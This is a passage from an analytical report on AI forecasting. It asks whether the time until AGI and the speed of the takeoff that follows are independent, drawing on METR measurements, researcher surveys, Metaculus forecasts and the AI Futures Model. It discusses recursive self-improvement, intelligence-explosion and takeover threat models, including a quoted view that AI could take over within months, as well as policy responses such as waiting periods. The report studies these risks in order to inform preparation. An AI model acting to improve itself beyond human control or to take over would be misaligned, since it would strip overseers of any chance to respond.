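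Most of these explanations are consistent with AI helping somewhat, though nostalgebraist's might hold even if AI didn't help at all. METR's investigators had far better data than their critics, so AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic by October 2026. The public evidence is too limited to say whether AI had made total progress 1.2 times or twice as fast.

### What the measurements can and cannot distinguish

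The argument for separating the two intervals depended on the assumption that before AGI, machines contribute nothing to their own improvement, or too little to make the process self-sustaining. METR's findings make it hard to defend the claim that machines contribute nothing, but they don't establish whether the contribution is still too little.

A single measurement of how much AI has sped up research can't show whether the process will sustain itself. Fermi's reactor illustrates the problem. Below the critical point, the chain reaction multiplies the activity of stray neutrons by 1/(1 − *k*). Suppose human researchers are like the stray neutrons, and AI has doubled total research activity. If the total has settled at twice the human level, *k* is 0.5, far below the level needed for the process to sustain itself. But activity in a pile with a *k* just above 1 also passes through twice the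 original level as it rises. Fermi's team waited to see whether the trace of neutron activity would flatten.

For AI, the equivalent would be several years of measurements under similar conditions. If better tools gave researchers a lasting but limited boost, progress should continue along a steeper line or slow again as ideas get harder to find. If the feedback sustains itself, the line should keep getting steeper. The public data so far fit a single increase in slope about as well as a continuing acceleration.

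A weak explosion would be especially hard to detect. In the standard growth equation with an exponent of 1.05, roughly what Davidson and Houlden's median values imply, four doublings of software efficiency would shorten the doubling time by only 13%. METR's confidence interval for the acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to reveal a change that small. With an exponent of 1.2, the same four doublings would shorten it by 43%, which researchers might notice if they had a good measure of efficiency.

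AI's help also makes the returns to research, r, harder to estimate, because we need to know how much research input produced the observed gains. The number of researchers used to be a fair approximation of that input, but it is a poor one if each researcher now has help from AI equivalent to between four and twenty extra people. The more labour AI added, the lower the returns implied by a given gain in efficiency.

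Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. By her arithmetic, a great deal depends on whether it compounds, but the size of the present speed-up cannot establish that it will.

Even so, feedback that started before AGI makes the two intervals hard to forecast independently. Suppose that in late 2025 AGI was eight years away at the old pace of research. If AI doubles the pace and nothing else changes, AGI takes four years. If the pace is twice the old one in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, AGI takes two years and three months, and research is then already going at eight times the old pace when takeoff begins. A forecaster who assumes the old pace until AGI and then adds a separate takeoff will expect AGI too late, and may also count acceleration that happened before AGI as part of the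 takeoff.

In its May review, METR found a similar mistake in Anthropic's argument that its model posed little risk because it could not automate research. METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

### If an insight is still missing

Someone who believes that AGI depends on a key insight can accept every measurement above, because the measurements concern improvements to an existing kind of AI, mostly on tasks with checkable answers. If large language models are the wrong kind of algorithm, as Steven Byrnes believes, improving them twice as fast may bring us no closer to AGI. The time until AGI would still be the time it takes to find the right algorithm, and the speed of progress afterwards would still be a separate question.

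That reading also depends on today's AI not helping people find the insight. Suppose human researchers have a 2% chance of finding it each year, so the average wait is fifty years. If AI gives them ten times as much labour, and labour is all that matters, the yearly chance rises to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, and the average wait falls to between five and six years. If experiments matter as much as labour, the search goes only about 3.2 times as fast, and the average wait is sixteen years.

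This is harder for Byrnes to avoid because he expects the missing algorithm to need very little computing power. If experiments also need little of it, researchers looking for the algorithm will seldom have to wait for chips, so extra labour should help them more than it helps people who train large language models.

His best defence is that the search needs a kind of judgement that current models lack. METR's experience with AI-designed evaluations supports this, since a model that can't propose a useful test of AI probably won't propose a new theory of learning either. A stronger test of the claim would let models choose their own research directions and have specialists judge the results a year or two later, without knowing which directions came from people.

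If the insight did arrive, today's acceleration would still affect the progress that followed. Greenblatt expected the first versions of a new kind of AI to be very inefficient and to take researchers a long time to improve. Much of that work would be ordinary engineering, such as writing faster code and running many small experiments, and AI already helps with both.

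## What forecasters say about each interval

Most published forecasts of advanced AI give only a date for AGI. A few surveys, forecasting questions and models also cover the speed of progress afterward, and some forecasters have revised both estimates several times. Their revisions give some idea of whether a change in one estimate tends to come with a change in the other.

### Surveys of researchers

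In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, and 170 of the 549 people they contacted replied (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). To avoid loaded terms such as "AGI", they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is a lower bar than doing essentially all cognitive work as well as skilled people.

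The survey asked respondents for the years by which high-level machine intelligence would exist with 10%, 50% and 90% probability. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. It then asked them to assume that such intelligence would exist at some point, and to estimate how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of its arrival, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Because this second question assumes that high-level machine intelligence arrives, someone could answer it without a view about the date.

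| Group | Replies | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
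| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

The groups that expected high-level machine intelligence sooner also expected a faster takeoff. We would see this pattern if people's views about both intervals depended on how hard they think intelligence is to build. But there are only four groups, and people who attend AGI conferences are probably more optimistic about AI in general. We also can't tell from the group medians whether the individuals with the earliest dates expected the fastest takeoffs.

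The typical answers for two years and thirty years roughly match a steady chance of a few percent a year that superintelligence arrives. If the chance is 10% in each two-year period, the chance within thirty years is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%, close to the 75% that people gave. For the most-cited researchers, a 5% chance every two years gives 54%, and they answered 50%. These rates imply a median takeoff of about thirteen years for the whole sample and twenty-seven for the most-cited researchers. Someone who expected either a very fast takeoff or a stall would have answered differently, perhaps with 50% for two years and 60% for thirty. Some respondents may well have thought that way, since the thirty-year answers had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points.

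AI Impacts put similar questions to larger samples of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans within two years of human-level AI. In 2022 the median respondent gave a 60% chance that this would happen within thirty years of human-level AI. AI Impacts also asked about an argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. In both 2022 and 2023, about half of the respondents thought there was at least an even chance that this argument was broadly correct.

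Sarma and colleagues note that the median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved thirteen years earlier between the last two surveys, to 2047. The expected wait fell from 38 years to 24, but respondents were about as divided over the explosion argument as before. This suggests that many researchers treat the date and the speed of later progress as separate questions, although agreeing with an argument is not the same as estimating how long takeoff will last.

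### Forecasts of the gap on Metaculus

Volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus estimate the length of takeoff directly. Barnett (2020), in *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked how long it would take to get from a "weak" AGI to a superintelligent oracle, an AI that answers questions. The user casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked how long it would take to get to the first superintelligent AI of any kind. Weak AGI here means a system that passes a short list of tests, so it may be far from being able to do all cognitive work.

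In late October 2025, the median forecast was 22.4 months for the oracle (240 forecasters) and 32.6 months for superintelligent AI (332 forecasters). For superintelligent AI, the combined forecast gave a 25% chance of less than about nine months and a 25% chance of more than eleven years.

Over the previous year the two medians had moved in opposite directions. The median for Barnett's oracle question was 19.7 months in December 2024, when it had 231 forecasters, and 19.1 months in February 2025. In February, Metaculus forecasters gave a 3% chance of a gap shorter than a day and a 15% chance of one longer than thirty years. The median for casens's question about superintelligent AI fell from 42.2 months in November 2024 to 29.9 months in July 2025. The two questions cover nearly the same interval, so much of this movement is probably noise.

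Metaculus's forecasts have also seemed to contradict each other. At one time, the community expected strong AGI in 2038, eleven years after weak AGI, but expected superintelligence only about ten months after weak AGI. Together, these forecasts put superintelligence a decade before strong AGI. In the discussion of *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, readers suggested that different people answer each question and that some forget to update their forecasts.

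Another reader pointed out that we can't simply subtract one median from another. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely:

| Future | Weak AGI arrives in | Superintelligence arrives in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year |
| B | 5 years | 30 years | 25 years |
| C | 20 years | 21 years | 1 year |
| Median | 5 years | 21 years | 1 year |

The forecaster's median dates for AGI and superintelligence are sixteen years apart, but the median gap between them is one year. These figures are consistent, so we can't infer how long people expect takeoff to last from a survey that covers only the two dates.

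### A model that produces both intervals

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, built a model that calculates both intervals from one set of assumptions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses milestones instead of a single definition of AGI:

- An Automated Coder can replace the entire coding staff of a company that is trying to build AGI.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher can do all of the company's AI research, so its human researchers are no longer needed.
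- A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work.
- A superintelligence is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

TED-AI is the milestone closest to this report's definition of AGI. The project usually measures takeoff from the Automated Coder, so part of what it calls takeoff happens before AGI.

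The model estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive by extending METR's trend in time horizons to the level the forecaster thinks full automation of coding requires. It adjusts the trend because growth in computing power and staff may slow, AI already helps with research, and each doubling of the time horizon may be easier than the last. The next stage depends on research taste, or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The last stage, in which AI improves itself without human help, begins when AI matches the best human researcher in both taste and coding.

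The project runs the model many times, using the same equations but different values for the uncertain quantities, and each run gives a date for every milestone it reaches. This makes it possible to check whether runs with early dates also have fast takeoffs.

In the last stage, research taste has to improve fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Let *m* be the number of times research taste doubles each time effective compute doubles. If *m* is larger than β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find, better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. With Eli Lifland's estimates, *m* was larger than β in 38% of runs. In the median run, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste improved. In 17% of runs, each doubling would take at most about 0.7 times as long as the one before, as in the model behind *AI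 2027*.

If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take 13 months at a ratio of 0.7 and almost nine years at a ratio of 1.2. Takeoffs in the model are faster than the nine-year figure suggests because computing power also keeps growing.

In December 2025 the model gave a 26% chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland, one of its developers, raised these by hand to 30% and 60%, largely because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy.

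### Why early dates and fast takeoffs go together in the model

In the model, earlier dates go with faster takeoffs. Among runs in which AI reaches superhuman coding in 2027, 35% have a ratio below about 0.7, twice the share among all runs. The project gives two reasons. Some assumptions make AI more helpful to research both before and after coding is automated, so they shorten both intervals. The developers also built in a correlation between how fast AI's coding improves and how fast its research taste improves.

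Only the first reason follows from how the model works. The built-in correlation is the developers' opinion, and someone who thinks coding and judgement improve independently could remove it. So the 35% follows from the developers' assumptions and isn't independent evidence that early AGI would mean a fast takeoff.

Daniel Kokotajlo wasn't sure the correlation was right even when he published it. Part of him thought it should run the other way, with an extremely fast takeoff if AGI came late, because of the overhang and because the first methods to reach the threshold would probably use computing power inefficiently.

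METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts only one of the two intervals. Because it treats engineering and research taste as a single skill, it can estimate when AI will automate research but not what happens afterwards. METR also criticised the AI Futures Model for depending too much on whether doublings of the time horizon get easier. Changing that assumption can move the model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

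### A year of revisions

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts often enough for readers to compare how its estimates of both intervals changed. A note in *AI 2027* says the team considered 2027 the single most likely year when the scenario came out, but its medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario.

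| Revision | Time until AI automates coding | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3 to 5 years longer | Slower |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 to 2 years shorter | Slightly faster for Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | Slightly shorter | Somewhat slower in the model |
| November 2026 | Much shorter | Probably faster |

In December 2025 the project replaced the model behind *AI 2027*. The old model did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, and it overestimated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. Correcting these errors added about two years to the forecast wait. The new model also had a slower median takeoff, mainly because the developers now estimated that research taste would improve more slowly.

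By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had concluded that time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters' medians for TED-AI also became about a year and a half earlier, so the gap between the two milestones stayed roughly the same.

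The clearest case of the two estimates moving in opposite directions came in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives median dates for the Automated Coder of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The two who had forecast this before now expect it slightly sooner. But the forecasters had also started to simulate the time it takes to train each new model, which made takeoff somewhat slower. According to the AI Futures Project, Halstead also gave a 25% chance that some unknown bottleneck would make takeoff last at least six months. Training time matters in a takeoff that might otherwise last a few months, though it hardly affects a wait of several years.

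The project has also used a method that scales both intervals by the same factor. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, everything takes about 1.5 times as long (1/0.65), so the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Stretching the takeoff this way is reasonable if one cause is slowing progress in general, but it is a mistake if the delay comes from something that won't matter later, such as slow growth in the number of human researchers.

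### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed led several people to shorten their forecasts that month. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's help accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed AI development. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. This was a very large change for Lifland, whose August median for the Automated Coder, an earlier milestone, was 2030.

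They extended the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line, which gave July or September 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Extending Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027, and requiring the runs to also match a lower estimate for May gave later dates.

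Discarding runs in this way affects both intervals. In the remaining runs, AI helps research a great deal, and in most of them it continues to do so after replacing human researchers. The forecasts for 2027 also imply a quick transition. If the Superhuman AI Researcher has a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and TED-AI has a 50% chance, then TED-AI also arrives by that date in about five out of seven cases where the Superhuman AI Researcher does.

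The weakness of this method is that fewer than 4% of the model's runs match reality, so the model may be missing something, and the runs that do match may not be a good guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no strong conclusion.

In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) varies their model by distinguishing between judging whether a small experiment will work at full scale and judging whether a measured gain is useful in practice. AI can get feedback on the first fairly easily, but the second is much harder to check. If AI improves equally fast at both, the model predicts TED-AI in June 2027. If it improves at the second only a sixth as fast, the date moves back 20 months, to February 2029.

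Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, changed his view almost as much. In 2025 he expected a long wait, because models couldn't keep learning on the job as people do, and then something like fast progress, because solving that problem would make AI suddenly much more valuable. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would still have said superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and superintelligence by 2030.

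Patel's main reason is AI's rapid progress in mathematics. AI had solved famous problems without showing much ability to ask deep new questions, and he thinks AI research needs that ability less than mathematics does, because companies mostly want to know whether a training method works, not why. Persistence and wide knowledge might therefore be enough to find many improvements. He shortened both intervals because he concluded that AI would soon do AI research and that automated research would fit a great deal of progress into a single year.

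Patel, however, uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that is at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which the AI Futures Project would call TED-AI. "Superintelligence by 2030" is therefore closer to a date for AGI, and does not cover how long AI would then take to far surpass those experts.

Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. In 2018 Christiano argued for a slow takeoff. But world output has not recently come close to doubling in four years, so if AI made it double during 2027, the takeoff would count as fast by his test. His argument that useful AI would exist first would still hold, since companies already earn billions from it.

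Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. He thinks TED-AI or superintelligence would follow such a researcher quickly. He therefore disagrees with Lifland and colleagues more about when the researcher will arrive than about how fast takeoff will be.

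Two founders of Google DeepMind have forecast when AGI will arrive, but not how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that in October Demis Hassabis put AGI two to three years away. Since 2001, Shane Legg has given even odds of human-level AGI by 2028, and in November 2026 Digg reported that he had provisionally raised this to 65% for what he calls "Minimal AGI". Legg could be right about 2028 whether superintelligence follows six months or twenty years later.

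### Do the two estimates move together?

Forecasters who revised both estimates have mostly moved them in the same direction. The AI Futures Project lengthened both in December 2025 and apparently shortened both in November 2026, and Patel shortened both. But respondents to the AI Impacts surveys brought their dates forward by thirteen years without becoming noticeably more convinced of an intelligence explosion.

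When the Metaculus community dated strong AGI to 2038, it expected a gap of about ten months between weak AGI and superintelligence. By late 2025 it expected AGI sooner, but estimated the gap at two to three years. The gap can grow without anyone becoming more sceptical of an intelligence explosion, because people expect weak AGI earlier when new models almost pass the tests for it. For example, someone might expect weak AGI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2031, then see a model that almost passes and change the first date to 2027. The gap would grow from one year to four, even though their forecast for superintelligence stayed the same.

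How forecasters revise their estimates seems to depend on the kind of evidence they are responding to. METR's report measured how much AI speeds up AI research, which matters both before and after AGI, so forecasters shortened both intervals. Better coding results mainly changed their estimates of when AGI arrives, while more realistic training times mainly changed their takeoff estimates. So if a forecaster moves AGI five years closer, it helps to know why before guessing how their takeoff estimate should change.

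A survey could test this more directly by asking the same people for both estimates every year and publishing each person's answers as a pair. It could also ask how fast they would expect takeoff to be if they learned that AGI will arrive in 2028, and how fast if they learned that it will arrive in 2050. People who gave the same answer for both dates would be treating the two intervals as statistically separable.

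### Why these forecasts are weak evidence

The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same definition of AGI in different ways shifts the forecast date by ten to fifteen years. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, answers also depended on whether people gave a probability for a certain year or a year for a certain probability. Takeoff questions may have the same problem. Müller and Bostrom asked about periods of two and thirty years, and the answers imply a median of about thirteen. Metaculus asks for a number of months, and its medians are under three years. The two groups differ in many other ways, but someone who has to answer in months may well think of a shorter period.

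The people who answer are also not a random sample. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 115 of the 170 replies came from conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised, and only 29 came from the most-cited researchers. Müller and Bostrom excluded people who answered "never" from the average dates, which removed 28 people from the 90% estimate. The AI Futures Project's forecasts come from a handful of colleagues who discuss their views with each other.

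The agreement in November 2026 is less impressive for a similar reason. Lifland and colleagues, Patel and many others were responding to the same METR report, and most of that report's strongest evidence isn't public. Patel also thanked Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of his essay. If METR's estimate is too high, several of these forecasts will also be wrong.

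Nobody has yet been able to check a takeoff forecast against an actual takeoff. The Metaculus question about superintelligent AI is due to close in 2150 and resolve in 2200, so forecasters can't expect to learn from their mistakes. Forecasts of the time until AGI get some feedback along the way. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared *AI 2027* with events and found that progress had been slower than they predicted, and METR's report showed that AI had sped up research sooner than the pair's later model predicted. To get similar feedback on takeoff, forecasters would need to predict how fast AI research will accelerate over the next few months.

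## Using the two estimates together

Anyone who wants to know when superintelligence might arrive, or how long people would have to react to AGI, needs to combine the two intervals. This takes four steps:

1. Fix the endpoints, and use the same definition of AGI for both intervals. A forecaster who takes the date of a mild kind of AGI from one source, and a takeoff time that starts from a stricter kind from another, will leave out the years in between.
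2. Estimate the time until AGI as a set of probabilities for different periods, not a single year.
3. Estimate the takeoff time separately for each way AGI might arrive. Takeoff may be faster after an early arrival than after a late one, or the reverse, and a sudden insight may lead to a faster takeoff than decades of gradual work.
4. Multiply the probability of each arrival by the probability of each takeoff given that arrival, then add up the combinations that matter for the question.

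A forecaster can skip the third step and use the same takeoff estimate for every possible AGI date only if the two intervals are statistically independent.

### A worked example

The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five years ("early") and gives takeoff a 40% chance overall of lasting less than a year ("fast"). The chance of both is

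P(early and fast) = P(early) × P(fast, given early)

Suppose early AGI has a 50% chance and a fast takeoff has a 40% chance overall. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If a fast takeoff has a 60% chance after early AGI and a 20% chance after late AGI, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. If those two figures are reversed, it is 10%.

| How the intervals are related | Early and fast | Early and slow | Late and fast | Late and slow |
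|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Fast takeoff likelier after early AGI | 30% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Fast takeoff likelier after late AGI | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% |

In every row, early AGI has a total probability of 50% and fast takeoff 40%. Separate survey questions about each interval wouldn't distinguish these forecasts. The two separate estimates are consistent with any chance of "early and fast" from zero to 40%.

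The difference can determine whether a precaution is worth paying for. An emergency measure might help only if AGI is early and takeoff is fast, but in that case prevent losses worth five times its cost. It would break even if the probability of both were 20%, so it would be worth paying for at 30% but not at 10%.

The chance of a fast takeoff after late AGI also depends on why AGI came late. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the delay happened because intelligence is hard to build, and a 25% chance that it happened because researchers took a long time to find one simple idea. If a fast takeoff has a 10% chance in the first case and a 50% chance in the second, its overall chance is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 20%. Someone who swapped the 75% and the 25% would get 40%.

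### Which findings should move which estimate

New evidence often bears on one interval much more than the other.

| Finding | Time until AGI | Takeoff time |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers give AI an ability it lacked, such as learning on the job | Shorter | Little change, unless AI research depends heavily on that ability |
| A better measurement puts the returns to software research, r, well above 1 | Little change while humans do most of the research | Shorter |
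| Growth in the supply of chips slows | Longer | Usually longer, because AGI has fewer chips to run on |
| Training runs take longer | Slightly longer | Much longer, if takeoff would otherwise last months |
| AI research speeds up | Shorter | Shorter if AI is the cause and its help compounds |

Measuring r barely changes the forecast date of AGI, because a forecaster who extrapolates the past pace of AI progress has already accounted for the returns that produced that pace. It does change the forecast of what happens once AI supplies most of the research effort.

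Training time mostly affects takeoff. If takeoff needs six generations of models, six-month training runs instead of three-month ones add eighteen months.

A speed-up in research is the hardest finding to interpret. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, September 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that AI was completing 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. If AI did that 26% instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true speed-up could be larger because AI also helps with the work that people supervise closely.

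Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report the pace of AI progress, how they divide their research spending, and how much of the work AI does. Those figures would help forecasters separate AI's contribution from the effect of more staff or chips. The UK's AI Security Institute cautions in its *Technical primer* (2026) that progress could slow as automation spreads, so a rising share of automated work doesn't guarantee a faster pace.

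### Four inferences that often fail

Slow AI progress before AGI doesn't imply slow progress afterwards if the slowness came from something that AGI removes, such as a limited supply of human researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems could be growing about 25-fold a year. Suppose AI currently supplies only 1% as much useful research labour as people do. At these rates, someone watching only the total would have seen it grow by about 5% over the past year. Over the next year the total grows by 28%, and AI comes to supply about 25% as much as people. The year after that, the total grows more than fivefold, and AI comes to supply about six times as much as people.

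The calculation assumes that AI labour is as useful as human labour and that no other input limits research, so it doesn't show that takeoff will be fast. Takeoff could still be slow if ideas keep getting harder to find.

A fast takeoff is not in itself a reason to expect AGI soon, though others feel that an intelligence explosion must be close if it would take only months. A vivid story about a takeoff may make it feel closer. What the speed implies about the date depends on how the two intervals are related. In the worked example, a forecaster who became certain that takeoff would be fast should give early AGI a 75% chance if fast takeoffs are likelier after early AGI, 25% if they are likelier after late AGI, and still 50% if the intervals are independent.

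Arguing that takeoff will be fast because AGI is near reverses that inference and has some of the same problems. AGI may be near because companies are already using nearly all the chips they can get, which leaves a smaller overhang of unused chips, or only because the forecaster defines AGI in a way that is easy to meet.

Asking which abilities AI still lacks is more helpful. A reader of Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) imagined that full human intelligence requires three traits and that AI acquires them one at a time. By the time AI gains the last, it is probably far beyond people in the other two. Takeoff measured from AGI could then be short, and shorter still if the last trait took a long time to find. This account therefore gives no particular reason to associate early AGI with a faster takeoff.

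The fourth inference, that nobody can know how fast takeoff will be if nobody can know when AGI will arrive, fails because the two questions depend on different evidence. In 2013, Yudkowsky could therefore expect an intelligence explosion without claiming to know its date. Takeoff speed may still be unpredictable, but the fact that estimates of r fall on both sides of 1 is a better reason to think so than disagreement about the date.

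### How much warning people would get

Early AGI with a slow takeoff would leave little time to prepare but years to respond to the systems once they exist. Late AGI with a fast takeoff might leave decades to prepare, perhaps with no clear sign when AGI was near. People would have the least time if AGI were early and takeoff fast, and the most if AGI were late and takeoff slow, although a long wait also makes it easy to put off preparing.

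A long time until AGI doesn't guarantee a warning that it is near. In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that no event will make it clear to everyone at once that AGI is near and that it is time to act. He described a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors pretending not to care.

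Yudkowsky concluded that people often hold back because they fear looking foolish, not because they doubt there is a fire. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. But an alarm lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

He also argued that important inventions often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to scientists. A reader on the website MetaFilter replied that AI had the opposite problem, since people had been saying it was ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Both patterns are real, but a list of inventions that surprised experts leaves out those they expected soon and never got. The list therefore shows that AGI could arrive without much warning, but not that it is close.

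Another reader compared the wait for AGI to rolling a twenty-sided die until it lands on 1, since the last failed roll looks no different from the first. The comparison fits a search for a missing insight, but it fits less well if AI speeds up AI research for years before AGI, because people can then see the speedup as it grows.

The most practical reply was that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Researchers could pick a particular AI advance, agree beforehand on how they would respond to it, and rehearse. Another reader suggested asking specialists what they would treat as an alarm for AGI and how much warning it would give. A month's warning before AGI would be of little use if takeoff also lasted only a month.

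### The September 2026 warning

The paper by Chan and colleagues may be the closest thing so far to an alarm. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of deep learning, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. By Yudkowsky's account of alarms, their names may matter as much as their evidence, because officials can now take the idea seriously without the risk of looking foolish.

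*"AI教父"Hinton首篇RSI论文* (Dong, 2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, gives the paper's main calculation. If AI does all AI research and the returns resemble those in past data, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

*AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that the pioneers consider an explosion far from certain. They mention several obstacles, including limited computing power, diminishing returns and long training runs. But the article also quotes their reason for acting early: "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close."

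That warning depends on the speed of takeoff, not the date of AGI. Suppose a law takes eighteen months to draft, pass and enforce, and legislators start when AGI arrives. In the worked example, there is at least a 40% chance that takeoff ends before the law has any effect. This is true in all three versions of the example, because the result depends only on the overall chance of a fast takeoff.

### Is time worth more before AGI or during takeoff?

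*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives three reasons to value time during takeoff. People could study very powerful systems, developers could use each generation of AI to help align the next, and society adapts partly by trying out new systems and correcting mistakes. One commenter doubted that people could still judge the true abilities of an AI smarter than they were.

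A pause before AGI may shorten that later time. Another reader guessed that better algorithms matter about as much as better hardware, and that hardware would keep improving during a pause. If so, a six-month pause would shorten the later period by about three months. Anyone who shares Christiano's view that safety work is at least ten times as valuable close to the danger would oppose such a pause.

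But how much preparation fits into a month of takeoff depends on the kind of preparation. AI might do a great deal of alignment research, so a month could contain far more of that work than it does now. Parliaments, courts and treaty negotiations would speed up much less. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining that the past century's events took place in a decade. In their scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

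MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some solutions are feasible only before an intelligence explosion. For example, rivals may agree to share power while none of them knows who will be ahead, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards. So it makes sense to do slow institutional work before AGI and reserve the time during takeoff for work that needs the new systems. A government can follow that rule without deciding whether a month before AGI is more valuable overall than a month during takeoff.

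The same reasoning supports preparations that would be useful on many schedules. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes RAND's advice that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, because so much about takeoff is unknown. The strategy includes tools for verifying future agreements and emergency plans for crises. These preparations would still be useful if AGI arrived later than expected, though some would need updating.

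### Rules that don't need a date

A government that can't predict when AGI will arrive can still decide what should happen when AI reaches a certain level. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a rule in November 2026. A company with a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait substantially. The rule would apply the same way whether the model appeared in 2027 or 2040.

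A 60-day wait would also have more effect when progress was faster. If new models appeared once a year, it would delay each one's contribution for about a sixth of the time until its successor was ready. If they appeared every 60 days, each model could start helping only when the next one was finished. Legislators wouldn't need to know in advance which situation they would face.

A short wait before using a new model for research doesn't slow research by much, although Amodei compared the wait to a control rod in a reactor. In the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by only 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days (Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

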